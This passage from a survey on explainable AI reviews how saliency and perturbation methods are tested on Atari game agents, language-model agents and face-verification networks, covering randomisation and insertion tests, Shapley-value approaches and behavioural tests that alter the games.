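Huber and colleagues ran the cascading parameter-randomisation test, starting at the output layer. They measured the similarity between maps from before and after randomisation in three ways, by correlating pixel rankings, comparing local image structure, and comparing the directions of edges (HOG). Most of the methods passed about as clearly as the best gradient methods had in earlier work on image classifiers.

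LIME did well on two of the measures, but its HOG similarity stayed very high even with random weights. Huber and colleagues think this is probably harmless, and they are likely right. LIME's superpixels depend only on the screen, so the maps for the trained and the random network have the same borders between regions. HOG detects these borders regardless of the values inside the regions.

Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. That layer converts the network's last hidden activity into Q-values, so randomizing it should considerably change any map of the agent's decisions. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Replacing the formula with the one from occlusion made the maps depend far more on the output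 layer. The original formula adds up squared changes in all the Q-values, while occlusion's uses only the Q-value of the chosen action. They concluded that the original formula measures a general disturbance in the outputs.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose that blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and that W is the matrix of output weights. Noise Sensitivity then computes ½‖WΔh‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and there are n actions, the expected score is

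½ · n · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

After randomisation, the map therefore still roughly shows how much perturbing each region changes the hidden layer, and the trained lower layers determine that change. The original map probably looks similar because perturbations that change the hidden layer strongly also tend to change the Q-values. A score for a single action is w·Δh, where w is one row of W, and with random weights its sign can differ from region to region.

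The occlusion formula also keeps the sign of the change, whereas Noise Sensitivity squares it. Huber and colleagues introduced both differences at once, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ignoring the other actions and how much from keeping the sign.

### Restoring the screen

Huber and colleagues also used the insertion test, because the randomisation test doesn't measure fidelity. Their version starts from a fully obscured screen and restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They obscured the screen with either black or random noise. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so using it is like deleting objects. They tracked the Q-value, divided by its value for the intact screen, as a measure of state value, and the advantage as a measure of the agent's preference between actions.

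The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better. Huber and colleagues added the grey version of occlusion and the blurred version of SARFA after seeing the first results.

| Map | Q-value, black test | Q-value, noise test | Advantage, black test | Advantage, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
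| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC segmentation) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

On the Q-value, black occlusion scored 3.08 against 0.53 for random maps when the test also used black. When the test used noise, black occlusion scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. Grey occlusion reversed this, scoring 2.98 on the noise test and 0.32 on the black test. The two methods were applied to the same agent and states, and differed only in the colour of the square. Grey probably suits the noise test because random values between 0 and 1 average out to a medium grey. On the advantage, SARFA did well on the black test with a black fill and on the noise test with a blur. The blur result surprised Huber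 and colleagues, because people use blurring partly to avoid depending on a colour choice.

The insertion test turned out to have the same weakness that had ruled out the deletion test. It scores a map by how well it predicts the agent's reaction to one kind of altered screen, which favors maps made with the same kind of alteration. Medical imaging has the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the replacement strategy among the choices that affect perturbation-based tests, along with the size of the altered regions and the class whose confidence the tester measures.

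The reversal was just as clear on Frostbite, where black occlusion scored 5.65 on the black test and 0.56 on the noise test, while grey occlusion scored 0.50 and 3.54 on the same tests. It was weaker on Space Invaders. On Breakout, grey occlusion did no better than black even on the noise test, and LIME did best on most measures. This may be because the settings for all the methods were tuned on Pac-Man, but Breakout also had the largest variation between states.

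### What the scores reward

The scores are hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the intact screen, so every curve ends at 1, and the area under a curve appears to be an average over all steps. A score of 3.08 would then mean that partly restored screens had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the intact screen. States with a small original Q-value probably inflate this average, because dividing by a small number magnifies any change. The standard deviation between states was 3.2, about as large as the score.

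A signed map can also produce such an overshoot even when it is correct. Occlusion ranks regions by how much their removal lowers the Q-value, so regions whose removal raises it come last. In Pac-Man, these might be the ghosts. The test would then restore the pellets before the ghosts, and for a while the agent would see a maze full of food with no danger. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes, which removes their sign, so a dangerous ghost and a valuable pellet both rank near the top. Part of its low score therefore probably comes from the missing sign rather than from a failure to find regions that matter.

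Huber and colleagues first considered rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this made the scores much less stable. They think this happened because the agents sometimes gave a fully obscured screen a higher value than the real one, which turns the rescaled curve upside down.

The best method also depended on which output the test tracked. On the black test, SARFA had the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout. Occlusion had the highest Q-value score on Pac-Man and Frostbite, and versions of LIME had the highest on the other two games. RISE came closest to working on all the measures, but it was far behind the best method on each. When the test used noise and tracked the advantage, random maps beat every method in the original comparison on Frostbite and Space Invaders.

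Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify in general which part of the screen was most relevant to a decision, because each measures something narrower. On Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with a black fill shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and black occlusion shows which objects' presence affected the agent's evaluation of the state. The researchers advise users to decide on the question first and then search for suitable settings. This is sensible, but users need a reason from the game itself for choosing a black fill, because if they test with black, they will find that black works best.

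The benchmark shows that fidelity scores depend on the settings and on the output. All four agents were DQNs with the same kind of convolutional network, so it provides no evidence about architecture. Huber and colleagues expect their findings about action and state values to extend to agents without visual input that choose from a list of actions, but they didn't test this.

### Claims based on maps

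Even an accurate map has to be interpreted. To see how researchers do this, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers that cited any of four kinds of saliency map for game agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation. In one, researchers saw a driving agent's map shift from the cars to the mileage display and concluded that the agent "celebrates in advance". Only three came with further experimental evidence.

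In one of these three cases, researchers suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They added a pellet next to its usual path, and the agent ignored it. In another, they turned the formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent went on shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent did not understand its oxygen supply, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. All three claims held up, so the other 43 aren't necessarily wrong just because nobody had tested them. But researchers may be more likely to publish a test that confirms their claim.

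The survey includes eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues, none of which has its own experiment. They did use agents with hint pixels to test whether the maps could expose a known cheat, but this doesn't confirm their inferences about strong agents, such as that the Space Invaders agent had learned to aim.

### Changing the game

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects or change the score and then draws the new screen. Moving a wall of bricks in ToyBox creates a normal-looking screen, whereas blurring part of a screen usually creates an image the game could never produce, and a network's response to such an image may mean little. The agents were convolutional networks trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C, and the team drew gradient maps, object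 saliency maps and Noise Sensitivity maps for each.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where the map highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either.

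This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. An agent that had only learned to use a tunnel in one place would respond differently to a tunnel elsewhere, and a faithful map should show that difference. Huber and colleagues make the same objection, that a claim can fail because the map is wrong or because people misread it.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. They changed the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score followed almost the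 same course as in a normal game. For the Noise Sensitivity maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was between −0.10 and −0.02.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency does not determine behaviour. They are right, but the maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing only the score affected how well the agent played. Someone who knows the game would be unlikely to suspect this without the map. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would make the agent play worse.

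The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames and then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. They report no correlation for any of the three kinds of map. Their own figures for Noise Sensitivity are less clear-cut:

| Enemy | Correlation of distance and salience in normal play | Correlation after moving the enemy | p-value after moving |
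|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

In normal play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when near, as the claim predicts, although distance accounts for at most a tenth of the variation. When the team moved the enemies, the effect remained only for enemy 1, which was salient more often than the others and therefore provided the largest sample. The data rule out a strong effect of distance, but a weak one remains possible.

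### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as an "exploratory tool" to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. They suggest specifying in each claim which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the objects and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Beylier and colleagues describe exploration as the main use of saliency maps for game agents up to 2025.

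This is a reasonable defence of the maps, and the Amidar score is a good example, but it only works if the maps show something surprising. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Pong where the maps didn't. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The importance maps of the team's convolutional agents looked sensible, but when the team made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent continued to play, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. The team discovered this shortcut by building a different kind of agent, whose decisions pass through readable concepts such as the distance between two objects.

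Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that those maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads viewers to think the agent is following everything relevant. The maps correctly mark the opponent's paddle as important, but they don't show that the agent is using it as a substitute for the ball. Viewers are also unlikely to think of testing this, because they expect a good player to watch the opponent.

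Blüml and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by altering the games themselves. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 games, many of them simpler than the original, such as a version of Freeway in which all the cars stand still. They tested five deep-learning agents, including DQN and PPO, on variations of up to 17 games, and all five did significantly worse than on the originals.

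Such tests need no saliency map, but they share a weakness with masking. A screen without an opponent is also unlike anything in the agent's training, so a failure may come partly from unfamiliarity rather than reliance on the missing object. Blüml and colleagues try to rule out greater difficulty as the cause by choosing changes that people handle easily. This shows that the agents adapt less well than people, but it doesn't separate reliance from unfamiliarity.

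### Agents trained with missing information

Another solution is to train the agent on incomplete inputs. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four, where players drop coloured pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. During training, they randomly hid the colour of some pieces, but the input always showed which squares were occupied and so which moves were legal. No fill is needed at test time, because the network has learned to play with pieces of unknown colour.

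This setup also provides something close to a correct answer for checking explanations. When the agent makes a winning move, it presumably relied on the three pieces that the move completes into a line. Wäldchen and colleagues took 500 final positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of the winning move, and checked whether the explanations ranked those three pieces highest. Their perturbation method estimated Shapley values, which average a piece's effect over many combinations of visible pieces. With up to half the colours hidden, the method found at least two of the three pieces in at least 75% of positions.

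Four methods that need access to the network did clearly better. One was Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised image classifiers. Either it works better on this network or the two tests measure different things. In both cases, a good result on one test evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Hiding more than half the colours made the Shapley values worse, even for an agent that had trained on fully hidden boards. Wäldchen and colleagues found that with so little information the agent's choices were essentially random in many positions, because its training had given it no clear goal there. Training an agent with missing information therefore doesn't guarantee good Shapley values. It also weakens the agent's play. Against one standard search program, the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66% of its games,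 compared with 94% for an agent trained on full information. The method also can't explain an existing agent, because it requires training a new one.

### Shapley values and later tests

The SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) works with existing agents and replaces the fill with averages over real game states. For a feature i out of n, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)], summed over all sets C of features without i

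where v(C) is the output when the agent knows only the features in C. To compute v(C), SVERL averages the output over the states that the agent visits in which those features have the same values. It therefore never shows the network an impossible screen.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates this with a grid of four squares. The agent's position has two features, x and y, and moving north is always best. The Q-value of moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. With neither feature known, the average is 8.5. For an agent in a lower square, learning y lowers the average to 8 whether or not x is known, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5 and that of x is 0. Yet y has no effect on how well the agent does, because the agent would go north without knowing it. When SVERL measures the reward the agent would earn without each feature, both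 values are zero.

The opposite error occurs in Tic-Tac-Toe. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function is zero in every state and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent needs to see the opponent's two marks to block it, and the reward-based version identifies them. A map with no arbitrary fill can therefore still be misleading if it explains the wrong output.

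Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of features, which is impossible for an Atari frame of 7,056 pixels. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained neural networks to estimate the values. They compared the estimates with exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training still converged reliably in versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but exact values could not be computed for comparison. Beechey and Şimşek note that a low training error there only means that one network has learned to match the estimates of another. The method's accuracy can therefore be checked only in games smaller than those where people would need it.

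Beechey and colleagues add that the values describe statistical contributions, not causal mechanisms. The earlier SVERL paper advises readers to test any hypothesis about why a feature contributed, much as Atrey and colleagues advise for saliency maps.

Papers from 2026 also use "fidelity" to mean different things. *ReShap* (2026) replaces an agent with a simpler, readable policy and defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which both choose the same action. This measure helps judge the replacement, but two policies can choose the same actions for different reasons. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would often make the same moves.

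*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) comes closer to the question of what an agent relies on by testing three gradient-based explanation methods on networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the stop that the plain gradient method ranked highest changed the network's next decision in about half of all steps. The other two methods scored within 0.02 of it on average, yet the three disagreed about which group of inputs mattered most. A deletion score like this can show that a method finds influential inputs, but not which of several different explanations is right.

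## Can one explanation method show that two game agents rely on different things?

An imperfect saliency method may still be good enough for comparing agents. If a method exaggerates large objects equally for every agent, then object size can't explain why the bricks in Breakout get three times as much importance in one agent's maps as in another's. This argument requires the method to make about the same errors on both agents. Equal fidelity is not enough, because two maps can be equally inaccurate but wrong about different objects.

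### Four training algorithms on one network

Beylier and colleagues used saliency maps in this way in a study first posted in November 2025 and later revised. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They labelled the objects on the screen, added up the importance of the pixels in each object, and averaged the totals over the same 50 screens for every agent. This gave the share of importance that each agent placed on each object, such as the ball or the bricks. They call these shares "attention", but the shares are unrelated to the attention weights inside a transformer.

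The main maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the network's output. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions q:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) × R_j

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 1 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.75 back to the first and 0.25 to the second. LRP needs the network's weights and activations for this calculation, so it is not a black-box method.

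In Breakout, importance first moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle for all the agents, before their results improved. It later shifted back to the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but not for the A2C and PPO agents. Playing strength doesn't explain the split, since QR-DQN ended with about the same score as A2C and PPO (around 400), while DQN ended with about 200.

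To compare whole lists of shares, the team measured the distance between every two agents in a game, which gives 780 distances for 40 agents, and ranked them from smallest to largest. The test, called ANOSIM, then computes

R = (mean rank of distances between algorithms − mean rank of distances within algorithms) / 390

where 390 is half the number of distances. R is 1 if any two agents from different algorithms are farther apart than any two from the same algorithm, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. It was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man.

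All four results have a p-value of 0.01, the smallest the test could produce. The team reassigned the agents to random groups 99 times and counted how often R was at least as high as for the real grouping. The real grouping is also counted, making 100 in total, so p cannot fall below 1/100. Some figure captions give p < 0.01, which is impossible with 99 permutations. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to split 40 agents into four groups of ten, so more permutations would very likely have given a smaller value. The high R makes the separation convincing, and the p-value adds little evidence.

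A high R still shows only that the maps differ. R would also be high if LRP made one kind of error on networks trained with DQN and another on networks trained with A2C.

### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues therefore changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. They measured the effect as

Δr = (reward with the new colour − normal reward) / normal reward

An agent whose score fell from 400 to 20 would have a Δr of −0.95. The control was to recolour the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels.

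| | DQN and QR-DQN | A2C and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of importance on the bricks (LRP) | about 60% | about 20% |
| Δr after recolouring the bricks | close to −1 | about 0 |
| Δr after recolouring the score display and wall | about 0 | about 0 |

This test is stronger evidence than the maps because it uses no saliency method, so errors in LRP cannot affect it. Game points also mean the same thing for every agent, unlike the outputs behind the maps. The control shows that not every change to the screen makes the DQN agents' performance collapse. The maps also identified the right agents and the right object, which would be unlikely if they were artefacts.

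The agents see the game in greyscale, so recolouring the bricks only changes how bright they look. The DQN agents evidently depend on the usual brightness, but the test doesn't show what they use the bricks for. The A2C and PPO agents might also use the bricks, for instance to see where a gap is, without being sensitive to their shade. The score alone doesn't reveal such differences, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* argues more generally that understanding these agents takes more than comparing reward curves. Beylier and colleagues ran the recolouring test only in Breakout, so for the other three Atari games, the claim that the algorithms rely on different things is based only on the maps.

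Another experiment changed only the reward. It used two versions of Pong with two balls, and 50 A2C agents were trained on each. In one version, the second ball earned nothing. In the other, the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost a point for missing it. The two groups' profiles separated almost completely (R = 0.97). One group's profiles placed more importance on the first ball, and the other group's placed more on the second.

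The team then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. Unsurprisingly, the agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share, and swapping the colours made no difference. More interestingly, the agents with no reward for the second ball still gave it some importance and sometimes played it.

PPO agents controlling simulated arms learned to press coloured buttons using both vision and their sense of joint position. The sight of the buttons mattered less to agents trained with fixed buttons than to agents trained with moving ones (p = 0.009). Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. They could have tested this by moving the buttons and seeing whether those agents failed, but they do not report doing so. When they repeated the comparison with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction,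 but the statistical test was inconclusive.

### The perturbation version

To check that their results did not depend on LRP, Beylier and colleagues repeated the Atari analysis with two gradient methods and a modified version of Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The original measures how much a blur changes the network's outputs. The modified version measures how much it changes the 512 units h of the last hidden layer:

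S = ½ × Σ (h_k − h′_k)², summed over all units k

This avoids comparing Q-values with logits. But the modified version reads a hidden layer, so it is no longer model-agnostic by the usual definition, which Saulières (2026) also uses in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

The modified version also does not use the output layer, so its map can highlight regions that change the hidden layer without affecting the choice of action. Replacing an agent's output weights with random numbers would ruin its play but leave the map unchanged. Huber and colleagues found a weaker form of this problem in the original method, but in the modified version it follows directly from the formula.

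The repeat used five agents per algorithm and covered Breakout and Space Invaders. The profiles again differed between algorithms, and DQN and QR-DQN strongly favored the bricks under every method. The sizes of the shares varied, however. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad, a gradient method, assigned noticeably more importance to the bricks than the other methods did. The team presents the agreement as similar-looking curves and does not calculate how closely the perturbation profiles match the LRP ones.

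In the custom Pong games, the perturbation method and both gradient methods placed more than 60% of the importance on the background. The perturbation method's blur probably accounts for part of this. A blur centred next to a small ball still affects the ball, but the method assigns the resulting importance to the empty pixels at the centre. A wide wall of bricks loses less importance to the background this way. The perturbation maps also gave the agent's score display more importance than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that importance spills over from the paddle when the paddle is close to the top wall. Someone with only the perturbation maps might have concluded that the agent relies on the score display.

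These errors should be similar for all the agents, because the agents share a network design and saw the same screens. The perturbation maps therefore support the claim that the bricks matter more to the DQN agents than to the A2C agents, though they don't support any particular percentage.

### Training settings can change the maps

The agents shared one design, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so the study compares training algorithms and provides no evidence about architectures. Beylier and colleagues define "algorithm" broadly, as a learning rule together with its settings, and some of those settings matter a great deal.

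DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past game situations that they reuse in training. The team suspected that the buffer draws agents towards rare but informative arrangements of bricks, so they trained agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 situations. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each curve averages only three agents, but part of the apparent difference between algorithms clearly comes from buffer size, which is an adjustable setting.

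*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect with the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. The study applied Noise Sensitivity to PPO agents that used the same algorithm and network but different discount factors. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 relied mainly on the ball. At the usual 0.99, the maps highlighted both the ball and the number of remaining lives, and at 0.9999 they highlighted the number of lives.

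Comparing two architectures requires identical training settings, as well as several agents per architecture to show how much maps vary by chance. Guo and colleagues measured this variation by training five PPO agents per game that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between their maps averaged 0.924, so a much lower correlation between two kinds of agent is unlikely to be due to chance.

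### Comparing agents with people

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to compare agents with human players on six Atari games. They trained a network on eye-tracking data from expert players, who could take their time over each frame, and used it to predict where a person would look on the screens the agents encountered.

The agents' maps correlated with the predicted gaze at 0.170 before training and 0.320 afterwards. Untrained networks therefore already showed more than half of the final similarity, presumably because moving or high-contrast objects both attract the eye and strongly affect a random network. The final correlation is not as low as it seems, because the gaze model's own predictions correlated with real gaze at only 0.562.

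During training, similarity to human gaze rose with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813. Any two things that improve during training will correlate, which weakens this evidence. Guo and colleagues also compared finished agents, which avoids this problem, using DQN, Rainbow, C51, A2C and two evolutionary algorithms. Better agents again had more human-like maps, with an average correlation of 0.631 over five games. The correlation ranged from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it was not statistically significant.

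For this comparison, the researchers had to remove the score display from every map. They explain that agents that estimate future reward respond to the score, so including it would have made the comparison unfair. The method worked on all the agents, but its raw maps were not comparable because the agents' outputs meant different things. Removing the score is reasonable in a study of human gaze, but in a study of what agents rely on, it could hide a real difference, since an agent may use the score to choose its moves, as in Amidar.

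Guo and colleagues also used the maps to diagnose mistakes. Just before the agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their maps were less human-like than usual, which suggests that they had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like than usual at that point, which suggests that the agents had noticed the ghost but chosen a bad move. Guo and colleagues did not test these explanations by changing the game, and they recommend such tests for future work.

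### Agents with different networks

*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021), a master's thesis that appeared online in 2023, comes closest to comparing architectures with a perturbation method. George trained six networks with the same actor-critic algorithm on Pong, Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. One had an LSTM core and the others used various kinds of transformer. He then drew Noise Sensitivity maps for all six.

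The thesis shows why black-box access is useful. All six networks compute attention weights or something similar, but these could not be used to compare the networks because one of the transformers discards object positions before its attention step. Where George could draw the built-in attention, it often barely changed from frame to frame. On the racing game Enduro, the LSTM network's blur maps followed the oncoming cars and the bends in the road, while its attention maps stayed mostly static.

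In Pong and Breakout, most of the networks had similar maps, which lit up as the ball came down towards the paddle or approached the agent's side. The exception was a transformer that attends to all positions in all remembered frames at once. Its maps also highlighted the upper half of the screen.

This might mean the network tracks the ball for longer, but there are other explanations. The network remembers up to 100 earlier frames, and its attention mostly fell on frames a fixed distance in the past. Since the blur alters only the current frame, the map misses more when an architecture uses its memory more heavily. In Breakout, this network also received screens of 42 by 42 pixels, while the others received 84 by 84. If George kept the blur the same size in pixels, it covered four times as much of the picture.

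George judged the maps by eye and used a single random seed, so there is no measure of chance variation. He did not test whether the agents behaved differently when something in the upper half of the screen changed. The agents also differed in skill, and the LSTM network mastered only Enduro and lost almost every point in Pong. The thesis shows that one perturbation method runs on six architectures, but it does not establish whether those architectures rely on different things.

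Later comparisons of this kind are rare, and those from 2025 and 2026 mostly use other methods. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) used Grad-CAM and LRP to compare five agents on the platform game CoinRun, one of which had a transformer. The agents also differed in training, since some received an extra reward for exploring. The fairest comparison is between the transformer agent and another agent with the same exploration reward. Their maps covered 35.2% and 33.0% of the screen, but without margins of error, such a small gap means little. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of driving agents. In several scenarios, attention to risk rose with danger under one reward scheme and fell under another, which again shows how much training can matter.

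Behavioural tests are easier to apply to agents with different designs. The HackAtari tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* included agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, so blur could not be applied to their input in the same way. On simplified Atari games, these agents generally kept more of their performance than a pixel-based PPO agent, but they still lost much of it. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent, lost more than half of its score on 10 of 15 games. The tests measure very different agents on one scale, but they don't show which part of the screen each agent relied on.

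### Language-model agents

Language models that play games read text, so a perturbation method has to remove words, messages or tools instead of pixels. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for such an agent's tools by sampling combinations of them. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 records of language-model agents at work, mostly using software tools. One of their two baseline methods applies occlusion to text by leaving out one instruction, message or tool result at a time.

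Chen and colleagues write that researchers cannot yet compare such methods consistently across different kinds of behaviour, and their collection is meant to help. A language model annotated the correct answers, and people then reviewed them. A high score therefore shows that a method agrees with the annotators about what caused an action, but the agent may have relied on something else. Each record also has exactly one main cause, although two instructions may each have been enough to cause the action.

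Researchers have learned more about what these players rely on by changing the game and observing their moves. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe without changing its structure, which is the language equivalent of recolouring the bricks. In one version, players choose numbers from a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The models recognised the game much less often in the heavier disguises but played about equally well, so their remaining mistakes probably don't come from badly remembered tic-tac-toe positions.

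*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested a model on 1,000 repeated two-action games. The test was not black-box, because the researchers read the model's beliefs about its opponent from its internals and worked out the best action given those beliefs. The model often gave that action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a lower probability when it was labelled "B". Writing the beliefs into the prompt only partly corrected this. The model therefore relies on the label, which has no bearing on the game.

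## How well do perturbation methods carry over to face-recognition networks?

Most comparisons of game agents vary the training and keep the architecture fixed. Face recognition is better suited to studying architecture, because researchers can download many trained networks that do the same task and run one explanation method on each. They first had to adapt the methods, because a face-recognition network has no class probability or Q-value to track as they perturb the input.

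### Two photographs and one score

To verify a person's identity, a system passes two photographs through the same network and obtains two embeddings, E_A and E_B, usually of 512 numbers each. It then computes their cosine similarity

s = (E_A · E_B) / (‖E_A‖ × ‖E_B‖)

and accepts the pair as a match if s is above a threshold. In identification, the system compares one photograph with a whole database and picks the face with the highest score.

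Explanation methods for classifiers don't fit this arrangement well. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025), in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems*, avoid the problem by training a small classifier for every enrolled person, so that the usual methods apply. Explaining an existing system requires tracking the similarity score instead.

The resulting map describes a pair of photographs, so the same photograph gets a different map when it is paired with a different one. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) define the task as marking the regions the network treats as similar when the system accepts the pair, and the regions it treats as dissimilar when the system rejects the pair.

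Networks also use the similarity scale differently. In *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, Knoche and Rigoll (2022) use the cosine distance d = 1 − s, which runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 2 for opposite ones. They mention a transformer, FaceTransformer, with a threshold of about 0.2. On that network, a black square that raises the distance by 0.1 moves a perfect match halfway to rejection. On a network with a threshold of 0.8, the same change would move it only an eighth of the way. Raw changes in distance therefore can't be compared directly between face networks, just as raw Q-values can't be compared directly between game agents.

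### Removing and adding parts of a face

Mery and Morris published six kinds of saliency map for face verification in 2022. As Knoche and Rigoll describe them, all six rely on how the matching score changes when one of the two photographs is altered, and none needs access to the network. In another paper that year, Mery measured how much each part of a face contributes by removing it and by adding it, alone and in combination with other parts. Later papers call this method MinPlus.

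Testing both removal and addition helps identify redundant parts, which plain occlusion can miss. Suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.70 and the network can recognise the person from either eye. Removing the left eye might lower the score only to 0.68, which makes the eye look unimportant. Adding it to an empty picture might raise the score from 0.05 to 0.40, which shows that the eye carries plenty of information.

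Knoche and Rigoll's own method, xFace, is a more systematic version of occlusion. It moves a square across a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels in steps of 5 pixels and computes an embedding for every position. If d_i is the distance with square i in place, d₀ the original distance, and M_i a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, the map is

S = (1/N) × Σ (d_i − d₀) × M_i

Positive values mark regions where the two faces are similar, because covering those regions lowers the measured similarity, and negative values mark dissimilar regions. The method repeats this with squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels, divides each map by the area of its square and averages the three maps. By the paper's formula, this produces 441 + 361 + 256 = 1,058 altered copies of each photograph.

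With two photographs, the user also has to decide what to compare each altered copy with. Knoche and Rigoll offer three options:

- Method 1 compares it with every altered copy of the other photograph and averages the distances.
- Method 2 compares it with the intact photograph.
- Method 3 covers the same place in both photographs, which gives one map for the pair and works best when both faces look straight at the camera.

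Covering both photographs gives the two faces a shared black square that has nothing to do with identity. Lu and colleagues warn that this can make a system mistakenly match two unrelated faces, and they mask only one photograph at a time in their own method. Even so, when they ran xFace for comparison, they found Method 1 worked best.

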